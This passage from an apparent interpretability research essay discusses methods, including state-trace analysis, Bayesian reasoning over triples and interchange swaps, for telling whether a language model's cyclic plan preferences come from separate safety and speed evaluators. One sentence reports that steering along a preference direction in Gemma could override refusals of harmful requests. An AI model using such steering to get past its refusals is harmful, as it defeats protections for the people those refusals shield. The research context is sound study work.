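He also cites David Plaut's work, which suggested that damaging an artificial network without modules could produce a double dissociation, and Bullinaria and Chater's argument that this happens only in relatively small networks. If Bullinaria and Chater are right, the small control networks in the previous section could give more false positives than a language model would.

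Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, use "double dissociation" for a different pattern, in which one manipulation moves two measures in opposite directions. Testing for this pattern doesn't require proving that an effect is absent. It requires only that neither measure responds systematically in the wrong direction, though either may sometimes fail to respond.

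This version is less useful for choices between plans. Emphasizing safety makes the model pick Z over X more often and X over Y less often, but a single weighted sum would produce the same shifts. The general reason is that one hidden variable can raise one measure while lowering another (Henson, 2011, *How to discover modules in mind and brain*). Schmidt and colleagues avoid the problem because they know which way each measure should move. Without that knowledge, a researcher needs a more complicated pattern of results.

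### State-trace analysis

State-trace analysis tests whether one hidden variable can account for two measures across a set of conditions. The researcher plots one measure against the other, with one point per condition. If a single variable determines both measures, and each measure always rises or always falls with it, the points lie on a curve that only rises or only falls.

*State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* (Titz, 2025) illustrates this with travel. At a constant speed, longer trips take more time, so one variable could explain both distance and time. But if one trip takes 3 units of time and covers 1 unit of distance, while another takes 2 and covers 2, something else must vary, such as traffic. In Titz's example, moving one data point to create such a reversal lowers the correlation only from 0.96 to 0.89, but it rules out a single variable. A high correlation is therefore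 poor evidence that two measures reflect the same variable.

Henson argues that a single measure can't distinguish one module from several, because one module with a nonlinear response can produce almost any pattern in that measure. With two measures, three conditions can be enough if the results show a reversed association, in which the measures change in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair.

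In the running example, the measures could be X's advantage over Y and X's advantage over Z, computed as log-odds from the model's token probabilities. The researcher varies the gains on both speed and safety. The table uses the additive difference model with the cubed safety function, and negative numbers mean X loses.

| Speed gain | Safety gain | X's advantage over Y | X's advantage over Z |
|---|---|---|---|
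| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | −6.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7 | −2.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | −10.4 |

Doubling the speed gain raises X's advantage over both Y and Z. Raising the safety gain as well leaves X's advantage over Y above where it started, but its advantage over Z below. No single hidden variable can produce this pattern. With a weighted sum, all the points would fall on a straight line, because Y lies halfway between X and Z, so X's advantage over Z is always twice its advantage over Y.

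Varying safety alone would not have produced this result, because the safety gain would then be the only variable. The threshold rule is also hard to detect this way. Under that rule, changing the speed gain has no effect unless the gain is close to zero, so the points stay on one curve even though the model has two criteria. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* describes several processes as overwhelmingly likely to "break the line", but the threshold rule is a case where they may not. *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings* discusses other cases in which several hidden variables produce a single curve, and recommends repeating the analysis with a different manipulation.

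A broken curve also has more than one explanation. Titz notes that a measure may not rise steadily with the hidden variable. In experiments on networks, general damage could also break the curve. If a model prefers X to Y and Z to X as part of a cycle, damage pulls X's share towards 50% in both comparisons, lowering it against Y and raising it against Z. Compared with a condition that raises both shares, this looks like a second criterion, so the same plot should include random removals.

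The researcher also has to decide whether a small bend in the curve is real. *Fleeting Perceptual Experience and the Possibility of Recalling Without Seeing* favours Bayesian comparison of models with and without the constraint, because an ordinary significance test can provide evidence for only one of the two outcomes. The effort is worthwhile because ordinary dissociations can mislead. According to *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, many well-known dissociations depend on assuming a linear relation between the hidden variable and the measure, and disappear under state-trace analysis.

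State-trace analysis counts variables, so it can't count evaluators. For example, with both gains at 1, the single evaluator that weights safety at 0.5 for small gaps and 2 for large ones puts X ahead of Y by 1 and behind Z by 4. Doubling the speed gain improves both results, putting X ahead of Y by 3 and level with Z. With a speed gain of 2.5 and a safety gain of 2, X is again ahead of Y by 3 but behind Z by 6. A single evaluator can therefore also produce points that don't fit on one increasing curve.

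Henson adds that a reversed association between two places in a system shows only that separate modules exist at those places or somewhere before them. If later parts feed back into earlier ones, the modules could be anywhere. A language model that answers with one token computes forward through its layers, so the modules must be at or before the layers where the pattern appears. When a model writes out its reasoning, its output is fed back in as input, so this restriction no longer holds.

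### How evidence adds up over several triples

Suppose that removing the safety criterion turns a cycle into the predicted ranking X, Y, Z. That ranking would appear one time in eight if the removal had merely randomized the three pairwise choices, and one time in three if it had flipped just one of them, chosen at random.

| Triples that all show the predicted ranking | If choices are random | If one choice flips at random |
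|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 3 |
| 2 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 9 |
| 4 | 1 in 4,096 | 1 in 81 |

Suppose the prediction would succeed on 80% of triples if the model had a real safety criterion. It would then have a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of succeeding on all four triples. That is about 1,700 times as likely as under random choices and 33 times as likely as under random single flips. With one failure in four, these ratios drop to 60 and 4. The strength of the evidence therefore depends as much on the rival explanation as on the number of triples.

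These calculations assume that the triples are independent. If all four use the same wording, they may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the removal and the wording combine to make the model favour the faster plan for a reason unrelated to a safety criterion, and that when this happens all four triples give the predicted ranking. The probability of four successes without a criterion is then at least 10%, not the 1 in 4,096 calculated by assuming independence. Adding more triples with the same wording can't bring it below 10%.

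If each triple has its own wording, and each wording carries an independent 10% risk, the probability of a misleading success is 0.1 + 0.9/8, or about 21%, per triple. Four successes would then happen by accident only about 1 time in 490. The triples also share the safety direction, so it helps to re-estimate it from different training examples for each group of triples.

A model with a safety criterion would give the ranking X, Y, Z each time, and so would a single evaluator whose weights depend on the pair being compared. Because both hypotheses predict this ranking, observing it does not change their relative odds, however many triples are tested.

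### Can one evaluator imitate several?

Any pattern of choices fits a single evaluator whose weights depend on the pair, and a more elaborate single evaluator can also fit the choices made after removals. But a specific single-evaluator proposal also includes a claim about what the network stores before it answers, such as a weight for safety, and a swap can show that the network stores a verdict instead. Someone could then revise the proposal so that the evaluator calculates separate safety and speed verdicts for every pair before combining them. The evaluator would then contain two parts that each rank the options, and the remaining disagreement would be about what to call them.

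Evidence of a common evaluator is just as hard to interpret. Gilg and colleagues found that steering along one preference direction controlled Gemma's choices about as strongly when one task was harmful and the other benign as when the two were alike. Steering could even override refusals of harmful requests. Harm may be just one input to a general evaluation, but separate evaluators could also produce these results. Because a model must give one answer, separate evaluators would have to feed into a shared stage, and strong steering of that stage could overrule them all.

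The order in which the network combines and compares is more informative. If the model combines speed and safety before comparing the plans, it should compute one total per plan and no separate verdicts. If it compares the plans on each criterion first, the verdicts should appear in earlier layers than the preference. Gilg and colleagues found that the token marking the end of the user's message has an important causal role in the choice, mostly in the middle layers. A search for verdicts could start at that token, in the middle layers and those just before them.

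### When several explanations fit the same network

Swaps may not single out one explanation either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could check separately whether only the first is true and whether only the second is. When Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms on their network, both achieved perfect interchange accuracy, each in several different sets of neurons. When they instead looked for subnetworks first and then interpreted them, they found many that computed XOR perfectly by themselves,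 and several valid interpretations of each.

An account with one evaluator and an account with two could therefore both pass every swap on the same model. Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses: accepting any explanation that predicts and controls behaviour well enough, adopting stricter criteria, or requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

How much this matters for preference cycles depends on where the explanations disagree. If every explanation that passes includes a safety verdict and a speed verdict, but they place these verdicts in different activations, the researcher can still conclude that the model has both. If one explanation has separate verdicts and another has only a total, the researcher should look for swaps on which they predict different choices. XOR allows few such swaps because it has only four possible inputs, while the grid of speed and safety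 scores has 81 plans and 6,480 ordered pairs. A larger set of tests makes it harder for a wrong explanation to pass, although it can't guarantee that only one explanation will.

No explanation of a language model's behavior is likely to pass every test. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the usual standard of an exact match makes partial or imperfect explanations hard to compare, and proposes using distances between networks' internal values instead. For a preference cycle, a two-evaluator account that predicts 90% of swaps should count as little better than a one-evaluator account that predicts 88%, unless the difference comes from the swaps designed to distinguish the two accounts.

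### Results that would count against several evaluators

A cycle that reverses when the order of the options is reversed would count against any explanation based on competing criteria. So would cycles that are equally common when one plan is better on every criterion.

Other results would be consistent with several criteria but count against several evaluators. The clearest would be that removing speed produces ties between neighbouring plans even though the model still identifies the safer one, since a safety evaluator would have ranked them. Another would be that copying a safety comparison into a different prompt consistently changes how much safety counts but never carries over which plan was safer. One evaluator would also be the better explanation if every intervention that changed the effect of safety also changed the effect of speed by an amount that a single total per plan would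 predict.

By contrast, failing to find a safety direction is only weak evidence against a separate safety evaluator. The network might represent safety nonlinearly, spread it over many components or have a backup copy, and the researcher might have looked in the wrong layer. Sternberg similarly says of his own method that a failed prediction may mean that there are no modules, or that the researcher chose the wrong measures or manipulations. The method also can't identify a part as a module if nobody has managed to change it.

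A failed search is stronger evidence against an evaluator if the search usually finds evaluators that exist. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a safety evaluator, and the search never reports one that isn't there. If the search finds 40% of real evaluators, a failed search lowers the probability to 37.5%. If it finds 90%, the probability falls to about 9%. Researchers can estimate how often the search finds real evaluators by using control models like those in the previous section.
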